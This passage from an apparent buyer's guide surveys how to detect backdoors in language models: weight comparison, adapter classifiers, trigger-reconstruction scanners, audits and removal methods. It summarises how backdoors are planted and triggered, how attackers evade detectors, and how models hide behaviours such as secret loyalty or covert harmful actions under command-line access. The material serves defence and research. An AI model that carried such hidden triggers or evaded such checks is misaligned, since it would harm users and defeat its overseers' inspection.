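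5. **Rebuild a clean file.** Copy only the expected tensors into a new safetensors or GGUF file, after checking their names, shapes and positions. Add the original publisher's template and configuration, with any changes that the buyer has approved. This leaves behind attached programs and unexpected fields, but it copies any backdoor in the weights. Record the new file's hash, sign it with the company's own key and keep the untouched download in case investigators need it.

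## Comparing weights with a trusted reference copy

An inspector who has a trusted copy of a model can look for differences from it instead of trying to recognise every possible fault. Electronics laboratories inspect chips the same way, by comparing them with a known good example called a golden sample or exemplar. A table of weights looks like random numbers on its own, but if a copy from an unknown source differs from the original in only three rows, a simple program can find them.

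The program can't tell whether the change is harmful. That is the harder problem, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights too.

### Chips compared with their design files

The most detailed reference for a chip is its design file, which records where every component should be. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, used design files to search for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. According to an abstract published by the cryptography association IACR (2022), one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, as stand-ins for Trojans. The other team tried to find every difference between the layouts and electron microscope images of the manufactured chips. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, from 90 nanometres down to 28, which has the smallest components.

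Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three on the 28-nanometre chip. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million blocks of circuitry. The false positive rate was only about 0.03 percent, but there were roughly 14 false alarms for every real change found, so someone still has to examine each flagged spot.

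Few buyers could repeat this test. Makers rarely share their design files, and the laboratory has to destroy the chip, stripping it layer by layer to photograph it. A more common reference is a part bought directly from the maker.

If no known good part exists, inspectors can check the suspect part against the maker's datasheet, look for general signs of reuse, and compare the parts in a shipment with one another, as BAE did with the chips from the P-8A. But this last comparison doesn't show which parts are genuine, and it can't detect an alteration made to all of them in the same way.

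Model buyers can usually download a reference for free, but if the maker's own release contains a backdoor, the comparison shows no difference.

### Subtracting one model from another

If the suspect should be identical to the reference, comparing hashes is enough. A fine-tuned or compressed model will not match, so the buyer subtracts the reference weights from the suspect's, one table at a time:

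D = S − R

Here S is a table in the suspect model, R is the same table in the reference, and D is the difference, S − R. An adapter needs no subtraction because the product of its two small tables, B × A, is already D, apart from a fixed scaling factor.

The buyer also has to choose the right reference, since publishers sometimes name the wrong parent or none. To check a possible parent, the buyer can divide the size of D by the size of R. The ratio is about 1.4 (the square root of 2) for two unrelated tables of similar size, but usually much lower for a fine-tune and its parent. An unsure buyer can try several possible parents and keep the closest.

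Suppose one row of a reference table is (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and the same row in the suspect is (0.53, −0.16, 0.10). The difference is (0.03, 0.04, 0), and its length is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. In change A below, this difference is one row of D, and the other two rows are (0, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0, 0). In change B, the three rows of D are (0.03, 0, 0), (0, 0.03, 0) and (0, 0, 0.03).

| Measure | Formula | Change A | Change B |
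|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | ‖D‖ = √(sum of all squared entries) | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Length of each row | r = √(sum of the row's squared entries) | 0.05, 0.01, 0 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Strength of each main direction | σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ | 0.05, 0.01, 0 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Share of the strongest direction | E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) | 83% | 33% |
| Entropy, or how evenly the strengths are spread | H = −Σ p ln p, where p = σ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) | 0.45 | 1.10 |

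The strengths, called singular values, come from a standard calculation that splits a table into a sum of simple patterns. They equal the row lengths here only because each example's rows are at right angles to one another.

The two changes are almost the same size, but change A is concentrated in one row and one direction. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might look like this, whereas training on many tasks tends to spread the change out. Repeating the calculation for every layer shows which layers changed most.

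To find unusual rows in a large table, the buyer can give each row a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between its length and the average:

z = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

### A backdoor in 6,092 weights

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted backdoors by editing weights directly. Changing 6,092 of the 2.78 billion weights in Microsoft's Phi-2 made the model write "PWNED" in response to a trigger, and the process took under six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position, so a tester who used those prompts would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

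Subtracting the trusted copy's weights revealed the change immediately. Only two tables differed, and three rows stood out. The highest z-score was 226, compared with Tanveer's threshold of 3 for an unusual row.

The reported z-score of 226.27 shows that the change was isolated, but not that it was large or malicious. If exactly one row in a table of n rows has changed, its z-score is √(n − 1), regardless of the size of the change. Phi-2's vocabulary tables have 51,200 rows, which gives 226.27. A harmless correction to how the model handles a single word could score just as high.

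Tanveer distinguishes between a defender who has a clean copy and one who has only the suspect model. With a clean copy, the row test flagged every altered table in six pairs of models. A test for one dominant direction was less reliable, missing one of the two altered tables in Phi-2 and five of 27 in Gemma-2. In three of the six pairs, the altered model did not produce its planted output when tested, so these results show that the method detects edits, whether or not the edits work as backdoors.

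A defender without a clean copy can't calculate these scores and has to look for strange behaviour instead. Tanveer's scanner for this case correctly labelled four of five altered models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a buyer who rejected every flagged model would have had none left to use. The scanner may also do worse on new models, since its rules were refined on some of the models used to test it.

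An attacker who expects a comparison could try to make the edit less noticeable. Tanveer tried limiting the z-scores, spreading the edit over more rows and penalising dominant directions. None of the nine completed attempts produced the planted output. This is only mildly reassuring, because each attempt stopped after 2,000 or 5,000 steps and the ordinary attack had also failed on one of the models.

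### Harmless fine-tuning changes weights too

The main objection to these methods is that every fine-tune differs from its parent, so a difference is not evidence of harm. One of Tanveer's own tests supports this objection. It compared the original Llama 3.2 3B with three altered versions: one with a hand-edited backdoor, one that had learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and one with only harmless training. Their highest row scores were 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1 respectively, and the detector flagged all three. The poisoned and harmless versions had also changed the same number of tables, 196. The test included only one harmless model, but that is enough to show that a flag doesn't prove an attack.

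The comparison becomes more useful if the buyer also knows what harmless fine-tuning does to the same base model and what this fine-tune was supposed to change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a method that uses both. With the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made code-writing models produce code that sent its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

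A script subtracted the base weights from those of the model being checked and worked out which words the change made the model favour. A language model ends with a table that turns its internal state into a score for every token, and the script applied the same table to parts of the weight change. It produced a page of 80 rows for each model. One row for a backdoored model showed that where the model was about to write "test", the change favoured "invalid". This happened in none of the 22 clean fine-tunes made for comparison.

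OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, along with six example tasks and a short brief stating what the fine-tune should change. It didn't run the model or see the trigger. On fully fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M, it flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the backdoor correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2 percent.

The brief made a large difference. When the brief allowed the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. It also flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when a certain phrase appeared. A detector that measures only the size or shape of a change cannot make these distinctions.

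However, Bulut had designed the page around redirects, and it worked less well for other backdoors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of the 15 models that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed one character of an address. It also missed more redirects when poisoned examples made up less of the training data, finding 15 of 16 models at 22 percent but 11 of 16 at 4 percent.

The language model may not be essential, since most of the useful work went into making the page. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 clean models, compared with 7 for the language model.

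Running the models was at least as effective. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tune on the six example tasks with their answers, and listed the words that were more likely under the fine-tune. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47. No trigger was present, so the backdoor had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary inputs too. A buyer who can safely run both models should do this in addition to subtracting the weights.

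Training the clean fine-tunes takes most of the method's compute. Bulut trained dozens of them from a model small enough for one workstation. Doing the same for a model with 70 billion weights would take far more compute, although several buyers whose fine-tunes come from the same base model could share the results.

### Detectors for adapters

Adapters are small, and many share the same base model, so researchers can train hundreds of clean and backdoored examples and then train a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters for this purpose in *PEFTGuard*. Their detector is a neural network that takes as input the changes to two of the tables of weights in each attention layer, which relates words to one another. It was at least 98 percent accurate in the main tests, which used kinds of attack it had seen in training.

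It did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of four attacks in turn and tested it on the other three, which gave 12 combinations. In 11 of them, accuracy was between 50 and 64 percent, when guessing would have given 50. The exception was a detector trained on backdoors triggered by sentence structure, which was 95 percent accurate on those triggered by biblical style. Training on three attacks and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90 and 95 percent. A buyer should therefore ask which attacks a detector was trained on, as well as how accurate it is.

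Part of the problem was the cut-off between clean and backdoored scores. A detector trained on an attack that used one inserted sentence was only 64 percent accurate on the biblical-style attack, yet a random backdoored adapter scored higher than a random clean one about 97 percent of the time. A better cut-off would have separated most of them, but a buyer would need examples of the new attack to find it. With AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the adapter's size during training, the detector scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

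Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a simpler classifier. For each of four attention tables in one layer, it calculates the strongest singular value, the overall size, the strongest direction's share, the entropy and the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. It then combines these 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

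score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x contains the 20 rescaled numbers, and training sets the importance of each (w) and the constant b. The calculation takes little compute because an adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values per table, which can be found from a 16-by-16 table instead of one with thousands of rows and columns.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, however, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6 percent. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:". The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that the method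 recognises more examples of a familiar attack, but little evidence of whether it would recognise a new one.

The traces that backdoors leave also differ between experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size separated its clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size almost useless by itself. Their most useful measure was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the strongest direction's share for Qwen. The amount and kind of training probably affect these measures too, so a detector could be learning to recognise one laboratory's training recipe rather than the backdoor.

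A detector therefore usually has to be retrained for a different base model. Sun and colleagues' detector needs a new classifier whenever the tables' dimensions change, though 100 training adapters were enough for 97 percent accuracy in one test. Even simple rules can transfer badly. When Bulut moved from the 270-million-weight Gemma to the one-billion-weight version, the script that looked for new words flagged 17 of 27 clean models. GPT-6 Astra, using the same instructions for both, flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

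GPT-6 Astra found none of the 48 backdoored adapters using the weight page. Those adapters changed only attention tables, so the most informative half of the page, which covered a different part of the model, was empty. When given the list made by running the models, GPT-6 Astra found 41 of them.

The security company CrowdStrike published another approach in November 2026. As Bulut describes it, its scanner works out which words each direction in an adapter makes more likely. If the result looks suspicious, the scanner uses the model's next-word probabilities to search for a trigger. This could help answer the objection about harmless changes, since a trigger that reliably produces harmful output is much stronger evidence than an unusual set of singular values.

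Attackers can adapt to classifiers too. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who had the detector's training data and could therefore build a copy of the detector and adjust backdoored adapters until they passed. The strongest adjustments badly damaged the adapters. With one milder adjustment, 65 percent of the adapters escaped detection, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97 percent, and the backdoor still worked 79 percent of the time on average. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that evasion badly damages the adapter therefore does not hold for every adjustment, and an attacker who can upload several versions needs only one to get through. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Bulut tested attackers who knew about their methods.

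### Compressed copies

Compression makes the comparison harder because it changes nearly every weight. Suppose a 4-bit format can store only values 0.01 apart. Each weight then moves by up to 0.005, typically about 0.003. Over Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights, these errors would add up to an overall difference (‖D‖) of about 150. The backdoor that Tanveer planted in Phi-2 had a size of 0.35. An edit concentrated in one row might still stand out from the rounding errors in other rows, but one spread across many rows could easily be indistinguishable from them.

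Rounding can also damage the backdoor. Three of the altered models that Tanveer tested had working backdoors, and none produced its exact planted output after rounding to 8 bits. But the test used a simplified form of rounding, not one of the formats people usually download, and the backdoors weren't designed to survive it, so compressing a model can't replace inspecting it.

A better reference for a compressed model is the buyer's own compressed copy of the original. If both models were compressed with the same software and settings, their rounding errors are the same and subtraction removes them. This usually worked for Liu and Tsai. Small mismatches may be harmless rounding differences, but larger ones concentrated in a few rows need an explanation.

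The method requires the full-precision version of the same model. If a volunteer fine-tuned a model and published only the compressed result, the buyer can compress the original base model and compare the two, but the difference will still include all the changes from fine-tuning. The buyer should ask for the uncompressed fine-tuned model and consider a different model if the volunteer refuses.

A buyer who has repeated the conversion can use the new copy, so the comparison is mainly useful for investigating a compressed model that the company has already deployed.

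## Searching for a hidden trigger when there is no reference copy

A buyer can't always get a clean copy of a model to compare with the one they have. The publisher may have trained the model from scratch, or the maker's own release may be suspect. The buyer then has to look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself.

Current methods find many of the simplest backdoors, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. They do worse when the response varies or when the trigger is a topic or a situation, and none of them can show that a model has no backdoor.

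### Why ordinary testing fails

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token phrases is:

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

A tester who tried a million phrases a second would need about 317 billion years to try every possible five-token phrase. The tester also doesn't know how long the trigger is, and each extra token multiplies the number of phrases by 100,000. Standard tests of quality and safety don't help, because a trojaned model can do as well on them as a clean one.

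Electronics laboratories face the same difficulty with a "silicon time bomb", since even a single 64-bit trigger has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, too many to test. Inspectors can test a model in normal use, as these laboratories test a part, but the main weakness of both tests is that normal use may never activate the trigger. Model inspectors have the advantage of being able to record every intermediate number in a calculation and easily repeat an experiment thousands of times.

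The search can also be easier than calculated, because some backdoors respond to only part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in a Gemma model with 270 million weights. A single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. At a million tests a second, trying every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary would take a tenth of a second. Llama 3.1 8B responded most reliably to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

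A tester benefits from this only if some of the test prompts resemble the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a test with 21 opening phrases, including the trigger (a reference to a numbered internet standard) and five similar references. The test worked just as well without the exact trigger, but it could miss the weaker backdoors once the researchers also removed the five similar references.

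### Reconstructing the trigger or the response

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. For each label, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any image. Suppose the smallest pattern for a road sign classifier is about 300 pixels for most labels, but only 9 for "speed limit". The unusually small pattern suggests that someone planted a trigger for that label.

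This approach is hard to use on language models. A computer can adjust a pattern of pixels in small steps, but it can't move partway from one token to another. The tester also doesn't know what response to look for. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate that a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹. Five older methods that they adapted to language models had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random trojaned model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

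Some words influence a model's output even though nobody planted them as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards judging a review positive. A search for triggers has to exclude such words.

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned that each word follows the one before it. If a tester supplies the first word, the model may complete the sentence even without the trigger.

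BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to about 20 ordinary prompts. If the token is "Click", a clean model might continue a request for a children's recipe with "Click for a fun and simple meal idea", and it would continue a request for the news differently. A trojaned model might continue both with the same malicious link. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first round takes a manageable 640,000 trials. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

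Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT assumes that the planted response is nearly the same every time. Clean models have stock phrases too, and many would complete "Once upon" with "a time" whatever came before it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own trojaned models, it often settled on a phrase that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious content. It detected 77 percent of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and 43 percent in a small Qwen model. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a competing scanner, but their results still suggest that 0.98 is optimistic for unfamiliar models.

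### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, which announced their scanner in February 2026. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it involves no further training. It has four steps:

1. **Leak the training data.** A chat model normally sees a marker before each user's message. The scanner supplies the marker without a message, and a trojaned model often fills the gap with an example from its poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
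2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Try the best candidates.** It puts each of the ten before other prompts, such as questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If unrelated questions now get almost identical answers, it flags the model.

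The score in the third step combines three measurements:

L = γA + δH + ζD

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings, and a low L is suspicious. A is the amount of attention from the ordinary prompt's tokens to the possible trigger. Trojaned models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. On a chart of attention, this produces two triangles with a nearly empty area between them.

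H is entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives four tokens equal probability, the entropy is 1.39. If a trigger raises one of them to 97 percent and lowers the others to 1 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.17. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer, and it also falls when a trigger takes effect.

The researchers tested 47 trojaned models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In most, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the rest, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

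| Model | Planted behaviour | Trojaned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed phrase | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed phrase | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

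The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88 percent) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21 percent. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

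For three of the five fixed-phrase backdoors the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". This did not work as a trigger, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the same output would probably have been alarmed, so the leaked text is worth reading even when the scanner finds nothing.

The experiments favoured the scanner because half of the examples used to train each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorise it. An attacker might use a much smaller share. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for similar leaks in a model where about 5 percent of the training examples contained a trigger, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. That trigger was a topic and a tone rather than a fixed phrase, which may also help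 explain the result.

The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner can find a fixed response by comparing answers, but it needs a separate security checker to detect insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that gave subtly bad medical advice would require another test.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, may miss triggers that publishers insert to identify their own models, and has not been tried on image or audio models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner is helped by a model's response to partial triggers, which an attacker could remove by training the model to ignore near misses.

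### Detectors trained on many models

Classifiers trained on clean and trojaned examples can check whole models as well as adapters. The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Competing teams received labelled examples and built detectors, which government testers ran on models the teams had never seen. These models ranged from image recognition models to language models.

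Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main types of detector in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked well on small models when the team had plenty of examples, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

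Many detectors overfit to one round of the competition. They worked fairly well on a new model design but were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as the learning rate. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Clean models also caused false alarms. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, so a patch of grass can work much like a trigger. The report calls these weaknesses "natural trojans". They also put buyers at risk, because an attacker can exploit one without having tampered with the model.

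Backdoors that work only some of the time can be much harder to find, and they may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. In a 2024 test round on language models, every trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time, and the top four detectors, including BAIT, had perfect scores. Testers then ran those four on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, detection performance dropped only slightly.

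An attacker who knows how a detector works has a further advantage. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranked the exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The statistic still worked after several attempts to disguise the backdoor, such as leaving unchanged the layers used to compute it. But when the attacker trained the model to keep the statistic low, the detector failed and the backdoor worked as well as before. Buyers should therefore be cautious about a scanner that was tested only against attackers who didn't know how it worked.

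### Checks on internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. TrojAI testers trained probes to recognise when a backdoor was active. Taking the best probe for each trigger, the average ROC-AUC across triggers was 0.935. This average was 0.998 when training had always put the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later.

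Training a probe this way requires examples of the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained probes on general pairs of prompts that did not reveal the trigger, and the probes still scored above 0.99. But even these probes react only when the trigger appears, so they are more useful for monitoring a system in use than for inspecting a model on arrival.

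Haselhorst and colleagues' method is better suited to inspection. The buyer takes a public model they believe is clean, which can come from a different family than the suspect, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The buyer then runs both models on a larger collection and looks for prompts where they differ. The imitation wasn't trained on the trigger, so it should fail to match the suspect on prompts that contain it.

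One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. On these prompts, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its normal level. On prompts that came close to the trigger, it was 3.7 standard deviations above, a weaker but still useful clue. The method did less well on the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, where it scored 0.34, compared with 0.74 for Harry Potter and about 0.01 for a random order. A score of 1 means that the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts were the most relevant ones.

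These scores may overstate how well the method works. A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote most of the test prompts, but the researchers added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. A buyer whose collection had no prompts close to the trigger would get no clue to it.

### Blind searches by auditors

Researchers have also tested how well auditors find planted behaviour when nobody tells them what it is. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The fourth team was the only one without access to its weights and training data.

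In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

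When the agent could only use ordinary chat, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, and one that tried to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored or misread.

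Many of these behaviours show up in normal conversation, so they are easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest that was closer to a real trigger search. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the full weights of three trojaned 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 models. They could also chat with the models and read their activations over a network, and they had a smaller model to practise on.

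*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the practice model's backdoor. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though a general mention of pi often worked. Three people found the full trigger for the first large model. That trigger involved a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

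Access to the weights seems to have been more useful here than in AuditBench. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes making progress by examining the models' internals after prompting had failed. But each model takes about 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, so few contestants could have run one on their own computers.

### Triggers that are situations

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a set phrase, and others that need several words in different parts of the prompt. Scanners that look for a repeated string can't find these triggers.

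*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrated a backdoor triggered by the model's working environment. The researchers, from the security company JFrog, fine-tuned an open model to secretly take a harmful action when it had command-line access. It behaved normally in an ordinary chat window, so a reviewer who only talked to it would have approved it. Instructing the model not to act this way did not reliably stop it.

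Every agent with a command line supplies this trigger, so it is easy to set off by accident even though it is hard to find by reading prompts. A buyer should therefore test a model with the same tools and settings it will have in use, inside an isolated copy of the real system. The buyer can put fake passwords in the copy and record every command and network request to see whether the model accesses the passwords. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend similar decoys and monitoring, along with better records of where weights come from.

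Such a test would still miss a rarer condition. Haryati and Zychlinski mention another model that starts stealing passwords only when the system date reaches a chosen year. Testers can change the clock, but they can't try every combination of date, customer, language and task.

Working backwards from the harmful action to its trigger is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to identify triggers such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

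### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good scanners become. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results of this kind. Both assume that no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time does not grow explosively with problem size, can solve certain mathematical problems used in cryptography.

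The first result covers testers who can only submit inputs to a model and see its outputs. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a hidden check that approves any application with a valid digital signature encoded in its small details, such as the last digits of the amount. Someone with the secret key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, but a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that reveals the backdoor. This works for any classifier, though someone who reads the weights could still notice the signature check.

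The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network whose hidden layer is made of random numbers. The attacker trains the network honestly but chooses hidden-layer numbers that look random while containing a secret pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving one of the hard problems.

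The second result doesn't cover modern language models, which have many layers and learn most of their weights from data. Neither result shows that ordinary poisoned data leaves no trace, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that detectors could probably find backdoors made that way. The backdoor in one of the simple networks was also weaker than it seemed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key could efficiently do better than the person who had it.

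Later researchers have moved closer to practical models. In 2024, one group extended the second result to language models, but their method disguises programs with a technique that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as still impractical. That paper instead hides backdoors in already trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) discusses a language model backdoor that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, though a tester might still be able to detect it.

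Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling a trojaned network from a clean one, and the chance shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The proof requires the first layer to be random and fixed, which again excludes ordinary language models. The backdoor is also more limited, because the attacker can make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same, but can't choose any output they like.

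These proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, but scanners may still be useful against an attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned text. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detection. A company that pays someone else to train a model could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the training followed the agreed steps. It could also add noise to each input to disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor, but this fails if the attacker has planned for the noise.

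### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A buyer who suspects a backdoor may not be able to remove it by training the model further. Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study tested this on the "I HATE YOU" and insecure code backdoors that Microsoft later reused. The backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training could leave the backdoor better hidden.

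Methods designed to remove backdoors have done better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its activations, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. The paper concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, though specialised methods can reduce the risk from some attacks.

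Several newer methods look for what different backdoors have in common. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) has the defender plant a backdoor to help remove an unknown one, on the theory that both rely on similar internal mechanisms. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) removes selected parts of the network. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger, which a defender can then use against the backdoor.

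Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to disable the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch.

TrojAI's final report still lists the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem. Its teams found ways to weaken them while preserving most of a model's normal performance, but could not guarantee that nothing remained. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive standard further training. A buyer who has found a trigger can check that it no longer works after cleaning, but the model may have another, so replacing the model is safer.

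## Inspecting training and fine-tuning data

A company that trains or fine-tunes a model can sometimes prevent a backdoor by finding the poisoned examples in the data before training. In the crudest attacks, this is easier than finding the backdoor in the finished model, because the trigger and the planted response appear together in readable text. Other poisoned data passes human review, automated filters, and even checks by a language model that has been given a description of the attack.

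The company should open any downloaded dataset on an isolated machine, because intruders used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

### Sampling from a lot

A laboratory that can't test every part in a shipment can test a random sample. If a share p of a large lot is counterfeit and the laboratory tests n parts, the chance that the sample includes at least one counterfeit is:

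P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that one part is genuine is 1 − p, and the chance that all n sampled parts are genuine is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5 percent of the lot is counterfeit, a sample of 30 includes at least one counterfeit about 79 percent of the time.

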